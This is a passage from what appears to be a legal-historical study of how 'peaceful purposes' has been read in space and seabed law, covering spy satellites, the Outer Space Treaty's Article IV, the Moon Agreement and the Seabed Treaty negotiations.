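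The two governments also disagreed about what the photographs were for. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Surveillance from Space*, the United States claimed a legal right to know about warlike preparations inside a closed society, which made surveillance a form of defence. The Soviet Union replied that it would never start a war, so the satellites must be there to prepare an American attack. Its assurance was useless as evidence, because every government says the same about itself. But its concern about an attack was reasonable, because photographs taken to warn of missile bases could also be used to target them.

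In April 1963 Leonard Meeker, then deputy legal adviser at the State Department, made the American case by arguing that observation from space came within the freedom that the General Assembly had recognized in 1961. He did not rely on defence, and the uses he listed were civilian, such as spotting forest fires, tracking icebergs and measuring snow to estimate water supplies for irrigation. The examples were fair and showed how hard it would be to ban spying without also restricting useful satellites, but they also drew attention away from the satellites that had caused the dispute.

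American officials did not always use "peaceful" as Gore had defined it. In April 1966 the Bureau of the Budget (1966) wrote to Secretary of State Dean Rusk about possible uses of reconnaissance-type satellites "for peaceful purposes", and distinguished "these peaceful programs" from "our classified reconnaissance programs". The letter concerned budgets and secrecy and did not change the American legal position, but it used "peaceful" in its everyday sense of non-military, while in public the government defended the non-aggressive reading.

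### Why Moscow dropped the demand

In April 1963 the Soviet Union was still demanding a ban on intelligence satellites. The press report *Russia Proposes World Space Pact* lists the ban among the principles that the Soviet delegate Nikolai Fedorenko put forward that month. The Soviet Union had dropped the demand by December, when the General Assembly unanimously adopted a declaration of legal principles for outer space that did not mention intelligence gathering.

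The usual explanation is that the Soviet Union had acquired spy satellites of its own. Its first successful one, a Zenit launched as Kosmos 4 on 26 April 1962, returned film a few days later. But Soviet diplomats presented their draft that June and repeated the demand ten months later, so the first success alone does not explain the change. One flight may not have convinced the military that the system was reliable, and secrecy may have kept the diplomats from knowing much about it. By late 1963 Zenit had flown several more times, and a ban would have hurt the Soviet Union too.

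Soviet writing was also changing. Dore (1982), in *International Law and the Preservation of the Ocean Space and Outer Space*, cites a Soviet military text of May 1962 that openly called for using space for defence. In the same year Gennady Zhukov, a leading Soviet space lawyer, wrote that the UN Charter did not prevent a state from using space in self-defence. His position was close to Gore's, and he took it while his government was still asking for the ban.

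Other explanations are diplomatic. After the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, both governments wanted agreements, and in August 1963 they signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. In October they supported a General Assembly resolution against placing nuclear weapons in orbit. The UN space committee made decisions without voting, so the Soviet Union could not get its principles adopted over American objections. Some historians also point to the Soviet quarrel with China, which gave the Soviet Union a reason to photograph China too.

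The differences between the 1962 draft and the declaration of December 1963 favour the diplomatic explanation for the timing. The Soviet Union dropped the ban on intelligence satellites as part of a wider settlement in which it made other concessions. It had wanted to exclude private companies from space, but the declaration allowed them and made states responsible for their activities. Its demand for prior agreement became a duty to consult. Zenit probably explains why the Soviet leaders could do without the ban, and the desire for a settlement explains why they dropped it that autumn. The Chinese motive is plausible but harder to connect with the date.

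Moscow also had no good way to enforce a ban. It could shoot down a U-2, and the flights stopped after it did. But anti-satellite weapons were still at an early stage, and an American nuclear explosion high above the Pacific in July 1962 had damaged satellites regardless of who owned them. The difficulty of stopping satellites helps explain why they became an acceptable way to spy while spy flights through airspace, which did the same work, remained unlawful.

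### From toleration to protection

For nine years after 1963, the two governments tolerated each other's satellites without saying so in a treaty. Arms control changed their position. The Soviet Union would not admit foreign inspectors to its missile bases, and the United States would not accept limits that it could not check. Each side could use satellites to count the other's missile silos, large radars and submarines under construction, so negotiators could write limits on these things that each side would check for itself.

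On 26 May 1972 the two countries signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which restricted missile defences, and an interim agreement that froze the number of long-range missile launchers. The interim agreement is often called SALT I, after the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks that produced both texts. Article XII of the treaty and Article V of the interim agreement contain the same three rules. Each party must use the "national technical means of verification at its disposal" to check the other's compliance. It must not interfere with the other's means of verification, and it must not deliberately conceal anything in a way that impedes verification.

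National technical means are a state's own tools, above all satellites, for checking another state's compliance from outside its territory. The agreements never mention satellites, but both governments understood that the phrase covered them. Khrushchev had dismissed Open Skies as espionage in 1955. In 1972 the Soviet Union promised not to interfere with American satellite photography or to hide what the photographs were meant to verify.

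The protection covered only means used "in a manner consistent with generally recognized principles of international law", which excluded flights like those of the U-2, and only verification of these agreements. A satellite that intercepted radio traffic for war planners had a weaker claim, although an opponent could rarely be sure what a given satellite was doing and would risk a breach by attacking it. The rules bound only two states and lasted only as long as the agreements did. The interim agreement had a five-year term, and the United States left the ABM Treaty in 2002, but later nuclear treaties contained similar rules.

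Verification thus better explains why the two governments protected satellites in 1972 than why Moscow tolerated them in 1963. When Moscow stopped objecting, there was not yet an agreement for satellites to verify in this way. It stopped because it could use the technology itself and could not keep the Americans from using it. The two governments made a legal promise only once each wanted an agreement that depended on the other's satellites surviving.

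### How far silence counts as agreement

Under the International Law Commission's test, silence counts as acceptance only when the circumstances call for a reaction. Governments' silence after Sputnik is therefore weak evidence that they accepted reconnaissance, because they had no reason to protest against a radio transmitter launched for a scientific programme. Becker was right to infer only a narrow agreement from that silence. Gore was equally strict about customary law, writing in 1964 that outer space had no legally binding rules and that practice becomes law only if states follow it consistently over a period of years.

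Soviet silence after 1963 is much stronger evidence. The Soviet Union knew about the American satellites, was directly harmed by them and had already objected in detail, so it would be expected to keep objecting if it still thought they were unlawful. Instead it flew its own, and in 1972 it signed an agreement that assumed such satellites could operate lawfully, so from then on the case for Soviet acceptance no longer depended on silence.

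The silence of other countries is harder to assess. They could read about spy satellites in the newspapers, but the American government disclosed very little. The officers who reviewed the 1966 lecture recommended cutting a sentence on satellites and intelligence, partly because it might provoke discussion. In 1972, according to the NRO's *NSAM 156 Committee*, the committee that had grown out of Kennedy's memorandum was still studying how ratification of SALT would affect the policy on disclosure. It was 1978 before President Carter publicly acknowledged that the United States used photographic satellites to verify arms agreements. Other governments could not easily accept a practice that those responsible would not admit to. Still, most countries had heard the accusations at the UN in 1962, and few took them up.

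By 1972 this record made it very difficult to argue that photographing another country from orbit was unlawful. It gives less support to the general American definition of "peaceful" as "non-aggressive". A government may tolerate spy satellites because they help to verify a treaty, or because it cannot stop them, without accepting that every non-aggressive military use of space is peaceful. The Soviet Union dropped its objection to spy satellites, but it did not thereby agree that keeping an unused weapon in orbit is peaceful.

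## The Outer Space Treaty: non-military or non-aggressive?

The UN General Assembly adopted the Outer Space Treaty in December 1966, and it entered into force on 10 October 1967. By 2024 it had 114 parties, including every major space power. Its rules on armed forces are in Article IV (United Nations, 2002). The first paragraph specifically bans nuclear weapons and other weapons of mass destruction in space. The second is a peaceful purposes clause, but it covers only the Moon and other celestial bodies, such as planets and asteroids. Nearly all military activity in space takes place in Earth orbit, where that clause does not apply.

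### The weapons ban

Under the first paragraph, the parties promise not to place nuclear weapons "or any other kinds of weapons of mass destruction" in orbit around the Earth, install them on celestial bodies or station them in space in any other manner. The ban applies to weapons kept in space, so it does not cover long-range missiles, whose warheads only pass through space on the way to a target. An editor of the Woomera Manual, a 2024 handbook on military space law, makes this point in The Space Review's *The Woomera Manual on military law in space*. The United States and the Soviet Union could hardly have accepted a wider ban, because both relied on such missiles for nuclear deterrence.

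In November 1967 Robert McNamara, the US defense secretary, disclosed that the Soviet Union was developing a system to send a nuclear warhead into orbit and bring it down before it had circled the Earth once. McNamara said the system would not break the treaty.

The treaty does not define "weapon" either. The Woomera Manual concludes that a nuclear explosive sent to deflect an asteroid would not be one, because its purpose would be to protect people. But the same device could destroy a satellite. The Antarctic negotiators avoided this difficulty by banning all nuclear explosions. The 1963 test ban treaty would still rule out using the device on an asteroid, because it prohibits any nuclear explosion in outer space.

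### The clause on the Moon

The drafters took the second paragraph largely from Article I of the Antarctic Treaty. States must use the Moon and other celestial bodies "exclusively for peaceful purposes". They may not establish "military bases, installations and fortifications", test any type of weapons or conduct military manoeuvres there. The word "installations" is new and broad enough to cover an unmanned sensor. But the drafters left out the Antarctic ban on "measures of a military nature", along with the words "inter alia" and "such as", which show that the Antarctic list only gives examples. A lawyer could therefore argue that the lunar ban covers only the listed activities, an argument that would fail under the Antarctic Treaty.

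As in Antarctica, military personnel may do scientific research or serve "any other peaceful purposes". Equipment was more controversial. According to the UN records that Persoz examined, the Soviet Union, Hungary and Mongolia objected that an exemption for military equipment would be a loophole. The final text does not mention military equipment but allows "any equipment or facility necessary for peaceful exploration", which can include an air force rocket if the exploration needs it.

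Neither paragraph imposes a peaceful purposes duty in the space between celestial bodies, which lawyers often call the void. *SPS International Agreements*, a 1978 Space Studies Institute study of solar power satellites, noted that the duty omits the words "outer space". The negotiators knew of this omission, and Argentina and India each unsuccessfully proposed reserving all of outer space for peaceful purposes. Japan, Iran, Austria, Mexico, Brazil, Belgium and the non-aligned states also wanted the duty to cover more than celestial bodies.

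The two superpowers could accept a duty to use the Moon only for peaceful purposes because they had no military activity there. The Soviet probe Luna 9 had made the first soft landing on the Moon in February 1966. Nobody knew which country would land people first or what materials they would find, so the duty protected each government against the other's success. But both already had spy satellites in orbit and did not want to give them up.

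### The case for "non-military"

Many delegates in 1966 took "peaceful" to mean "non-military". The Soviet Union told the General Assembly that the treaty prohibited using the Moon for military ends. France and Belgium understood the clause as a ban on militarization. Some American authorities took "peaceful" to mean "non-aggressive". Hungary called this reading "improper" and therefore asked for a definition. The Indian delegate also regretted that others had asserted it.

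Persoz also draws support from the superpowers' refusal to extend the clause to the space between celestial bodies. Article III already requires states to follow the UN Charter everywhere in space, so if "peaceful" meant only compliance with the Charter, extending the clause would have placed no new limits on the superpowers. Their refusal suggests that they expected "peaceful" to restrict them more than the Charter did.

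This inference is good evidence of what the word meant to the superpowers, though they may simply have wanted to avoid a dispute over an unclear word. Persoz's further conclusion, that a good-faith reading in 1967 was "non-military", is a little too strong. The United States had publicly defined "peaceful" as "non-aggressive" in 1962 and 1965. It did not repeat the definition on the record during the treaty talks, but the Hungarian and Indian complaints show that other delegations knew about it. Most of them read "peaceful" as "non-military" but had not secured American agreement to that reading.

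The Antarctic model narrows that disagreement. During the talks, the United States itself wanted to base the Outer Space Treaty on the Antarctic Treaty, especially its ban on non-peaceful uses. A government that borrows a clause with a known meaning from another treaty needs a good reason to claim that the meaning changed. The exemption for military personnel also fits the non-military reading better, because soldiers doing research are not committing aggression and would not need an exemption from a ban on it. But drafters sometimes add such a sentence only to remove doubt. In 1959 the United States was willing to drop the similar paragraph from the Antarctic Treaty, provided everyone understood that soldiers could still do peaceful work.

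Among the scholars on this side, Persoz lists Philip Jessup, Bin Cheng, Marko Markoff, Ivan Vlasic and Manfred Lachs, most of whom wrote before 1990. A more ambitious version of the argument extends the non-military rule to orbit. It relies on the preamble, which recognizes a common interest in using space "for peaceful purposes", and on three articles. Article I requires states to explore and use space for the benefit of all countries. Article III requires them to act in the interest of international peace and security. Article IX requires a state to consult others before an activity that might seriously disrupt their "peaceful exploration and use" of space.

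None of these provisions can support a ban on military satellites. A preamble helps interpret a treaty's duties but does not create any. Article I is too general to show which satellites are unlawful, and a navigation system run by an air force benefits civilians everywhere. Article III refers to the UN Charter, which allows armed forces. Even if "peaceful" means non-military, Article IX would deny a spy satellite the benefit of consultation but would not make it unlawful. The drafters could have reserved all of outer space "exclusively for peaceful purposes", but they used that phrase only for celestial bodies.

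### The case for "non-aggressive"

The opposing argument starts from Article III, which Grunert reads as strong support for the American position because it applies both the UN Charter's ban on force and its right of self-defence to space. On this view, using satellites to watch, communicate and guide weapons is lawful preparation for defence.

The United States has applied this reading consistently since it ratified the treaty. President Carter's space policy of 1978 declared that peaceful purposes allow "military and intelligence-related activities in pursuit of national security". Grunert found a similar statement in every later American space policy up to 2020, and concludes that most spacefaring states now agree. Mercado (2025) describes a general consensus among scholars and space-capable states that the phrase means "non-aggressive or non-hostile". Japan, which had argued in 1966 for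 reserving all of space for peaceful purposes, later moved towards this reading.

The agreement is looser than these descriptions suggest. Before China and Russia proposed a treaty against space weapons in 2008, representatives of more than fifty states met to discuss the subject. According to a record that Persoz quotes, they described "peaceful" as "prohibiting weapons in space but allowing military uses of space". Other records of the discussions use the word "non-aggressive". A government can therefore accept military satellites as non-aggressive and still think that weapons in orbit are not peaceful. The United States does not accept this view of weapons in orbit.

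The non-aggressive reading makes the clause on the Moon plainly redundant. Article III already applies the Charter to "the Moon and other celestial bodies", so the words "exclusively for peaceful purposes" would repeat a duty from the previous article. Supporters of this reading can reply that the phrase introduces the list of banned activities that follows it. But that would make the sentence only a heading, and the drafters wrote it as a duty, using "shall".

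The right of self-defence also does not settle whether "peaceful" means non-military or non-aggressive, because states may agree by treaty to give up particular military preparations in particular places. The parties to the Antarctic Treaty gave up forts and weapons tests there while keeping their right to defend themselves, and states could do the same on the Moon.

Decades of military satellite use are also weak evidence of what "peaceful" means in the second paragraph of Article IV, because that paragraph does not apply in orbit. It does apply on the Moon, but no state has built a military base there. Official statements about the word are better evidence, but American policies do not distinguish between orbit and celestial bodies, and Persoz argues that this has blurred two separate legal regimes.

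Reading "peaceful" as "non-aggressive" gives odd results in orbit too. The Lieber Institute's *The Woomera Manual and Military Space Activities and Operations* (2024), written by an editor of the manual and a colleague, reports that in more than sixty years no state has called the jamming of its satellite a use of force. Deliberately blocking another country's signals may therefore break radio rules and still count as peaceful, though few people would use the word that way outside a legal argument.

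### No peaceful purposes duty in orbit

Grunert prefers the simpler position that there is no general legal duty to use outer space only for peaceful purposes. The duty applies on celestial bodies, while in orbit states are limited by the ban on weapons of mass destruction, the UN Charter and the rest of international law. In *False start* (2024), a master's thesis on offensive uses of space, Wiggins agrees that the drafters deliberately left the void between celestial bodies out of the peaceful purposes clause.

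P. J. Blount, in the commentaries by Cesari and colleagues, gives the principle a larger role, as part of customary law and a test of whether space activities are lawful. His reason is that states repeat it in nearly every UN resolution on space, though he concedes that its content is unclear. Custom requires general practice as well as repetition, and the practice here consists largely of operating military satellites. A customary duty therefore could not easily forbid what most of the states that made it were doing. If the duty forbids only aggression, it adds nothing to Article III.

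The text and the negotiating record fit best with a non-military rule on celestial bodies and no peaceful purposes duty in orbit. This reading also avoids the main objection to each of the others. If "peaceful" means "non-military" everywhere in space, almost every spacefaring state has been in breach for decades, and hardly any government believes that. A non-military rule that applies only on celestial bodies puts no state in breach. Buzz Aldrin was a serving Air Force officer when he walked on the Moon in 1969, but the exemption for military personnel allowed this because his mission was civilian. Nor is "peaceful" redundant on the Moon, since it is stricter there than the UN Charter.

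### Two manuals

Two groups of experts have written manuals that try to state the existing law on military space activities. The manuals do not bind governments, but they show where specialists can agree. The McGill Manual of 2022 contains 52 rules for peacetime and periods of tension. Its experts, who came from countries including Russia, China and the United States, agreed that space law has no general exception for military operations, one of its editors told Breaking Defense (*New legal manual on peacetime military space activities could aid norms drive*, 2022).

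The rules published by Jakhu and Freeland support the view that states have no peaceful purposes duty in orbit. They include military activities in the freedom to use space, and they reserve only the Moon and other celestial bodies exclusively for peaceful purposes. On celestial bodies, military activities "are forbidden as provided in the Outer Space Treaty". That wording could mean that the treaty forbids all military activities there or only the ones it lists, so experts who disagreed about the second paragraph of Article IV could all accept it.

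The Woomera Manual has 48 rules and also covers armed conflict. Its editors relied heavily on how states have acted, including when they stayed silent. In June 2022, 24 states commented on a draft at The Hague. According to study notes published online as *The Woomera Manual on the International Law of Military Space Operations*, the manual interprets "peaceful" as "non-aggressive" and rejects the complete demilitarization of celestial bodies. This is consistent with the title of the manual's fourth rule, which refers to "specified" military establishments and activities on celestial bodies, according to the contents listed by the bookseller Wildy.

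A method based on state practice works well for orbit, where there is plenty of practice to examine. There is almost none on the Moon, and the editors' policy elsewhere was to leave a question open when practice was missing. If the notes are accurate, the manual's position on celestial bodies has to rest on the treaty's list of bans and on official statements, and the 1966 negotiating record weighs against that position.

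### The Moon Agreement of 1979

The Moon Agreement, which the General Assembly adopted in December 1979, could have settled the question. It repeats the duty of exclusively peaceful use and the bans on bases, weapons tests and manoeuvres. It also bans threats, force and any other "hostile act" on the Moon, and using the Moon to commit such acts against the Earth or spacecraft. For its parties, "the Moon" includes orbits around it and flight paths to it, so the peaceful purposes duty extends to lunar orbit, which the Outer Space Treaty leaves out. The duty still does not cover ordinary Earth orbits.

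The negotiators again left "peaceful" undefined. When France signed in January 1980, it declared that the provisions on force only reaffirmed the Charter's ban on the threat or use of force. Persoz treats this declaration, which drew no protest, as a French move to the American reading. But its wording fits the new ban on threats, force and hostile acts better than it fits the separate sentence on peaceful purposes. It shows that France did not want "hostile act" to cover more than the Charter bans, but it is weaker evidence of what France thought "peaceful" meant.

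Only 18 states had ratified the agreement by January 2022, and Saudi Arabia has since withdrawn. The United States joined the other four UN space treaties but not this one (Semenchuk, 2025), and Russia and China also stayed out. France and India signed but never ratified. The main obstacle was the agreement's treatment of the Moon's natural resources, which it calls the common heritage of mankind. It requires its parties to set up an international regime for exploiting them once this becomes feasible. Governments that hoped to mine the Moon, or to let their companies do so, did not want to accept such a regime in advance. The agreement's failure is therefore weak evidence about support for its military rules, and it has too few parties to show how the parties to the Outer Space Treaty as a whole understand "peaceful".

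### A military communications satellite

A military communications satellite relays orders to troops, ships and drones. It carries no weapon and stays away from celestial bodies, so neither paragraph of Article IV prohibits it. It would be unlawful only if a rule against all military use applied in orbit. State practice on this point is clear. Steer (2021), in *Why Outer Space Matters*, reports that most technologically advanced states depend heavily on space for military purposes, including classified communications.

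The rules on radio also count against reading the treaty as a ban on military activity in space. The constitution of the International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency that coordinates radio frequencies, lets states keep their "entire freedom" over military radio installations. The McGill experts add that this freedom is subject to space law, so it could not excuse a breach of the Outer Space Treaty. Still, states would be unlikely to retain such a rule if they thought military radio satellites were unlawful.

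Private networks would make a non-military rule very hard to apply. According to the Lieber Institute, Ukraine's armed forces rely on the satellite internet service Starlink, although its head, Elon Musk, has said that it is for peaceful civilian purposes and "was not meant for wars". Article VI makes a state responsible for its companies' activities in space and requires it to supervise them. Under a non-military rule for orbit, the United States would therefore be in breach whenever it let Starlink carry Ukrainian military traffic, even though Ukraine is defending itself.

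Under the Charter, how a network is used matters more than who uses it. A government that knowingly provides satellite links for an unlawful invasion may share responsibility for it, but the same satellite may lawfully carry the orders of the army resisting that invasion.

### A conventional interceptor in orbit

A space-based interceptor is a satellite that releases a small missile to destroy a ballistic missile in flight. In January 2025 President Trump ordered the development of such interceptors for the missile defence system that he later named Golden Dome. The first paragraph of Article IV would ban an interceptor that carried a nuclear warhead, but it does not ban one that destroys its target by collision, because such an interceptor is not a weapon of mass destruction.

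The two superpowers read the treaty this way in 1972, when they agreed in their missile defence treaty not to develop, test or deploy space-based defences. They would have had little need for that rule if the Outer Space Treaty had already banned conventional weapons in orbit. The rule lapsed with the 1972 treaty in 2002.

The Charter prohibits threats as well as attacks, but deploying a weapon is not automatically a threat. In its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons, the International Court of Justice said that whether a threat is lawful depends on whether the force threatened would be lawful. A state that deploys an interceptor to stop incoming missiles signals that it would use force in self-defence. If the state announced that it would shoot down a neighbour's civilian rockets, the same interceptor would become part of an unlawful threat. Wiggins similarly argues that placing a weapon in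 space does not by itself violate the ban on force.

An interceptor's owner would have only a few minutes to decide whether a rising rocket was an attack, a test or a satellite launch. Intercepting a rocket by mistake could be an unlawful use of force, whatever the owner had intended. Some interceptors could probably also hit satellites in low orbits, so a rival cannot tell from the hardware whether they are meant for defence or for a first strike. These risks are a good reason to want a ban on such weapons. Governments have proposed several, which is evidence that the Outer Space Treaty does not already contain one.

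American military doctrine has become more open about attack. The Space Force's 2020 doctrine acknowledged "that the use of space is for peaceful purposes" (quoted in Grunert). Its 2025 framework for planners of combat in space, *Space Warfighting*, includes offensive options such as orbital strikes, terrestrial strikes and the disruption of satellite links, according to The Washington Times (2025). In the Space Force's announcement, *USSF defines path to space superiority in first Warfighting framework*, General Chance Saltzman, who heads the service, spoke of using capabilities "for offensive and defensive purposes" to deter and defeat aggressors.

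An operation can be "offensive" in this military sense without being "aggressive" in law. A country that is already under armed attack may strike the attacker's satellites if doing so is necessary and proportionate. That right would not cover striking first to gain control of space when no attack is under way or about to begin. The doctrine lists permitted methods but does not determine when a state may use them, so it can be consistent with the non-aggressive reading only if commanders observe the Charter's limits when they choose among those methods.

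### Soldiers at a lunar base

On the Moon, the second paragraph of Article IV applies. All the readings allow an air force doctor to treat scientists at a civilian station and prohibit a missile test or a fort. They differ over a sensor that an army installs near the station to track a rival's spacecraft. The non-military reading prohibits it. Under the non-aggressive reading, its owner could defend it as peaceful surveillance, but would still have to show that it was not a "military installation".

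Antonino Salmeri, one of Cesari's co-authors, thinks that armed forces may only support civilian work on the Moon and may not run their own exploration programme. He writes that there is universal agreement that the article bans all military activity on celestial bodies, including defensive activity. If the study notes on the Woomera Manual are right, the agreement is not universal. His requirement that civilians be in charge also goes beyond the text, which allows military personnel to be used for any peaceful purpose. In Antarctica, armies run research stations under a similar exemption. An army-run lunar laboratory would have a good claim to be lawful, although its position would be less secure than in Antarctica because the Outer Space Treaty adds "installations" to the list of banned military facilities.

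Weapons for guards are a harder case, because the paragraph bans weapons tests but does not mention possessing a rifle. The non-aggressive reading would allow a few guards to carry rifles for self-defence. Under the non-military reading, a government would have to show that the weapons served a peaceful purpose, and protecting a station against another country's soldiers is a military purpose. The crew could resist an attack under either reading, but the non-military reading would stop their government from arming them in advance.

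Parties could check some of this under Article XII, which requires them to open their stations, equipment and vehicles on the Moon to representatives of other parties, on a basis of reciprocity and after reasonable notice. The notice would give a crew time to remove a rifle but not a fortification. The treaty creates no such right for satellites in orbit, which is another sign that its drafters meant to control military activity more strictly on the surface than in orbit.

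The Artemis Accords will not settle these cases. They are non-binding principles for civil space exploration, which the United States and seven other countries signed in 2020 and more than fifty countries have now joined. The signatories affirm that their cooperation should be exclusively for peaceful purposes, but the accords do not define "peaceful". The principle extends to civil activities in lunar orbit, so it goes further than the clause in Article IV. But the accords cover only civil space agencies. A defence ministry's separate lunar base would fall outside them, though Article IV would still bind its government.

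The accords also support mining, and the Outer Space Treaty does not settle whether a company could turn lunar ice into rocket fuel and sell it for use in a military satellite. Salmeri accepts that extracted material is no longer part of a celestial body, but argues that the purpose of Article IV should still limit its use to peaceful ends. The McGill rules forbid using lunar resources for military bases, weapons tests and manoeuvres on celestial bodies, but include military activities in the general freedom to use space resources. The McGill position fits the text better. Under Salmeri's, a military satellite could lawfully burn fuel from the Earth but not fuel from the Moon.

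## The Seabed Treaty, 1967–1972: a weapons ban instead of demilitarization

In August 1967, two months before the Outer Space Treaty entered into force, Malta's ambassador to the UN, Arvid Pardo, proposed reserving the deep seabed for peaceful purposes. Engineers were learning to work at greater depths, and governments hoped to find minerals there but feared that rivals would build missile bases. According to *Seabed Arms Control Treaty*, a history by the Federation of American Scientists, the General Assembly set up a committee in December to consider the idea and made it permanent a year later. The United States and the Soviet Union preferred to discuss weapons elsewhere, so they took that part of the subject to the Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament in Geneva, which they chaired jointly.

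The United States was willing to accept a general clause from the start. In August 1968 its representative told the UN committee that the General Assembly should declare the deep ocean floor reserved exclusively for peaceful purposes, but added that the phrase "does not preclude military activities generally", so limits on particular activities would need a detailed arms control agreement. Gerard Smith, head of the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, sent the speech to the White House in early 1969 in *Memorandum From the Director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (Smith)*.

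On this reading, a peaceful purposes clause would have placed almost no limits on the United States. In August 1970, when the weapons treaty was nearly finished, the United States even proposed a separate seabed convention with such a clause and, as Dore notes, no definition of "peaceful". The Soviet Union wanted a text that explicitly prohibited military activity. The negotiators in Geneva were therefore choosing between a ban on all military activity and a ban on a few weapons.

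### The two drafts of 1969

The Soviet Union presented its draft on 18 March 1969. It would have banned nuclear weapons, other weapons of mass destruction, military bases, fortifications and other military objects from the seabed beyond 12 miles from the coast. All seabed installations would have been open to inspection by other parties on a reciprocal basis, as on the Moon under the Outer Space Treaty.

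The American draft followed on 22 May. It banned only fixed nuclear weapons, other fixed weapons of mass destruction and their fixed launching platforms, but the ban began three miles offshore. Parties could observe one another's activities and ask for consultations, but had no right to enter an installation. In his speech introducing the draft, recorded in the Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament's *Final Verbatim Record of the Four Hundred and Fourteenth Meeting* (1969), the American delegate Adrian Fisher called total demilitarization "scarcely practical or attainable", because states had used the sea above the seabed for war since almost the beginning of history.

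Fisher also pointed out that the three-mile line would add about two million square miles to the area of the ban. The Pentagon wanted the line for a different reason. In separate talks on the law of the sea, the United States was prepared to recognize 12-mile territorial seas in return for free passage through straits, and the military did not want to concede the 12-mile limit before securing that passage.

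### Why Washington refused demilitarization

The Soviet draft would have banned SOSUS, the network of microphones on the ocean floor that the United States used to listen for Soviet submarines. Senior American officials saw this problem by May 1968, according to the *Record of Meeting of the Committee of Principals*, published by the State Department's Office of the Historian. Secretary of State Dean Rusk asked whether the Soviets knew about SOSUS, and an intelligence official, Admiral Taylor, said they did. Rusk then predicted a standoff between an American proposal on weapons of mass destruction and a Soviet one for complete demilitarization.

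In public the Americans talked mostly about verification. Fisher told the Geneva committee on 15 May 1969 that visibility at the seabed was about ten yards and that a ban on every military object would be impossible to check. At the same meeting Nigeria's delegate, Sule Kolo, argued that complete demilitarization would make control simpler. The Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament's *Final Verbatim Record of the Four Hundred and Eleventh Meeting* (1969) records that he was willing to exempt defensive detection equipment.

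Each was partly right. Under a total ban, inspectors who found a military device would not have to work out whether it was nuclear. But they would have to look for many more devices, and a small sensor is far easier to hide than a missile base with its communications and maintenance hatches.

Kolo's exemption would have kept SOSUS out of the ban but left it open to inspection. The Joint Chiefs of Staff advised in April 1969 that the United States had more military and commercial installations on the seabed than any other country, while the Soviets were thought to have little or nothing there to inspect. A right of inspection could put the United States under pressure to reveal the location and function of its equipment. Ware forwarded this advice in *Memorandum From the Principal Deputy Assistant Secretary of Defense* (1969) and acknowledged that it reversed a long-held American view that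 every arms control agreement should provide for inspection.

The Chiefs opposed even the narrow ban. General Earle Wheeler, their chairman, had told the 1968 meeting about several systems under study, including "Turtle", a vehicle that would crawl or sit on the seabed, and missile tunnels called "Rocksite". None was in the Pentagon's five-year programme, but the Chiefs thought seabed weapons might one day favour the United States, because it had easier access to the oceans and the Soviet Union had more than twice as much land on which to spread its missiles.

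The prospect of losing the argument at the UN motivated the State Department. In *Memorandum From the Under Secretary of State (Katzenbach)*, Katzenbach warned the Pentagon in June 1968 that without a reasonable proposal of its own the United States risked isolation, and that the UN committee might adopt the Soviet plan or something like it. The Soviet demand for demilitarization thus helped produce the American offer of a weapons ban.

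### Why Moscow gave way

On 19 August 1969 the Soviet Union gave the Americans a new draft that dropped demilitarization and banned only weapons of mass destruction and their facilities. Smith (1969), in *Talking Points Prepared for Secretary of State Rogers*, observed that Moscow had given up a strong propaganda advantage. In return, Moscow asked for a 12-mile zone, the width of the territorial sea it claimed. Most of America's allies also preferred 12 miles to three.

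The Office of the Historian's *Telegram 154165 From the Department of State* (1969), a cable to the American mission at NATO, gives Washington's view of Soviet motives. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 committed the nuclear powers to negotiate on disarmament, and Moscow apparently wanted an achievable, concrete result. An agreement would also strengthen the Geneva committee, where the two superpowers had more control than in the General Assembly.

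These were American guesses, but the Soviet delegate Alexei Roshchin gave a similar explanation when the two governments presented a joint draft to the enlarged and renamed Geneva committee on 7 October. The Conference of the Committee on Disarmament's *Final Verbatim Record of the Four Hundred and Fortieth Meeting* (1969) shows him presenting the narrower ban as the quickest solution available and citing the non-proliferation treaty's promise of negotiations. The Soviet Union also had little chance of getting the broader ban it was giving up, since the United States had refused any ban that covered its listening equipment.

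In April 1969, two members of the National Security Council staff correctly predicted in *Memorandum From Spurgeon Keeny and Morton Halperin* that the United States would end up banning weapons that moved along the seabed as well as fixed ones, in exchange for Soviet agreement to leave other military activities unrestricted. The August draft omitted the word "fixed", which the Americans accepted on the condition that submarines remained free to rest on the bottom.

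Other governments made the superpowers revise the joint draft three times. The first version would have let any nuclear power block an amendment. Critics got this veto removed and secured a right to take suspected violations to the Security Council. Coastal states worried about their own seabed, and countries without deep-sea equipment wanted help in checking compliance.

The General Assembly approved the final text on 7 December 1970 by 104 votes to 2. El Salvador and Peru voted against, and Ecuador and France abstained. El Salvador, Peru and Ecuador claimed waters out to 200 miles, which probably made them wary of any treaty that set a boundary at 12 miles. The treaty opened for signature in London, Moscow and Washington on 11 February 1971 and entered into force on 18 May 1972.

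### What the text prohibits

Article I of the Seabed Treaty (1971) prohibits placing nuclear weapons or other weapons of mass destruction on or under the seabed beyond a 12-mile coastal zone. It also prohibits structures, launching installations and other facilities "specifically designed for storing, testing or using such weapons". Even an empty nuclear missile silo on the seabed beyond that zone would therefore violate the treaty.

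The United States added the word "specifically" to keep the ban from covering other equipment. Research stations and oil platforms are outside it even if somebody could adapt them to hold a warhead. But James Leonard, who presented the joint draft for the United States, said that a facility designed for nuclear weapons would not be exempt from the ban merely because it could also use conventional ones. This test is workable for dual-use equipment because it depends on design, which leaves physical traces, whereas the test of purpose in Antarctica often depends on what a government intends.

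Inside the 12-mile zone, a coastal state may place nuclear weapons on its own seabed. Other states may do so only beneath the coastal state's territorial waters, where the treaty does not apply. American instructions from May 1969, in Office of the Historian's *Telegram 75159 From the Department of State to the Mission in Geneva* (1969), show that the United States wanted to keep the option of putting weapons in an ally's territorial waters with that ally's consent, which this exception allows.

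"Emplace" seems to require a deliberate act. At the 1968 meeting Glenn Seaborg, the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, asked whether the United States would break the proposed ban if it lost another nuclear weapon at the bottom of the sea. William Foster, Smith's predecessor, said it would not.

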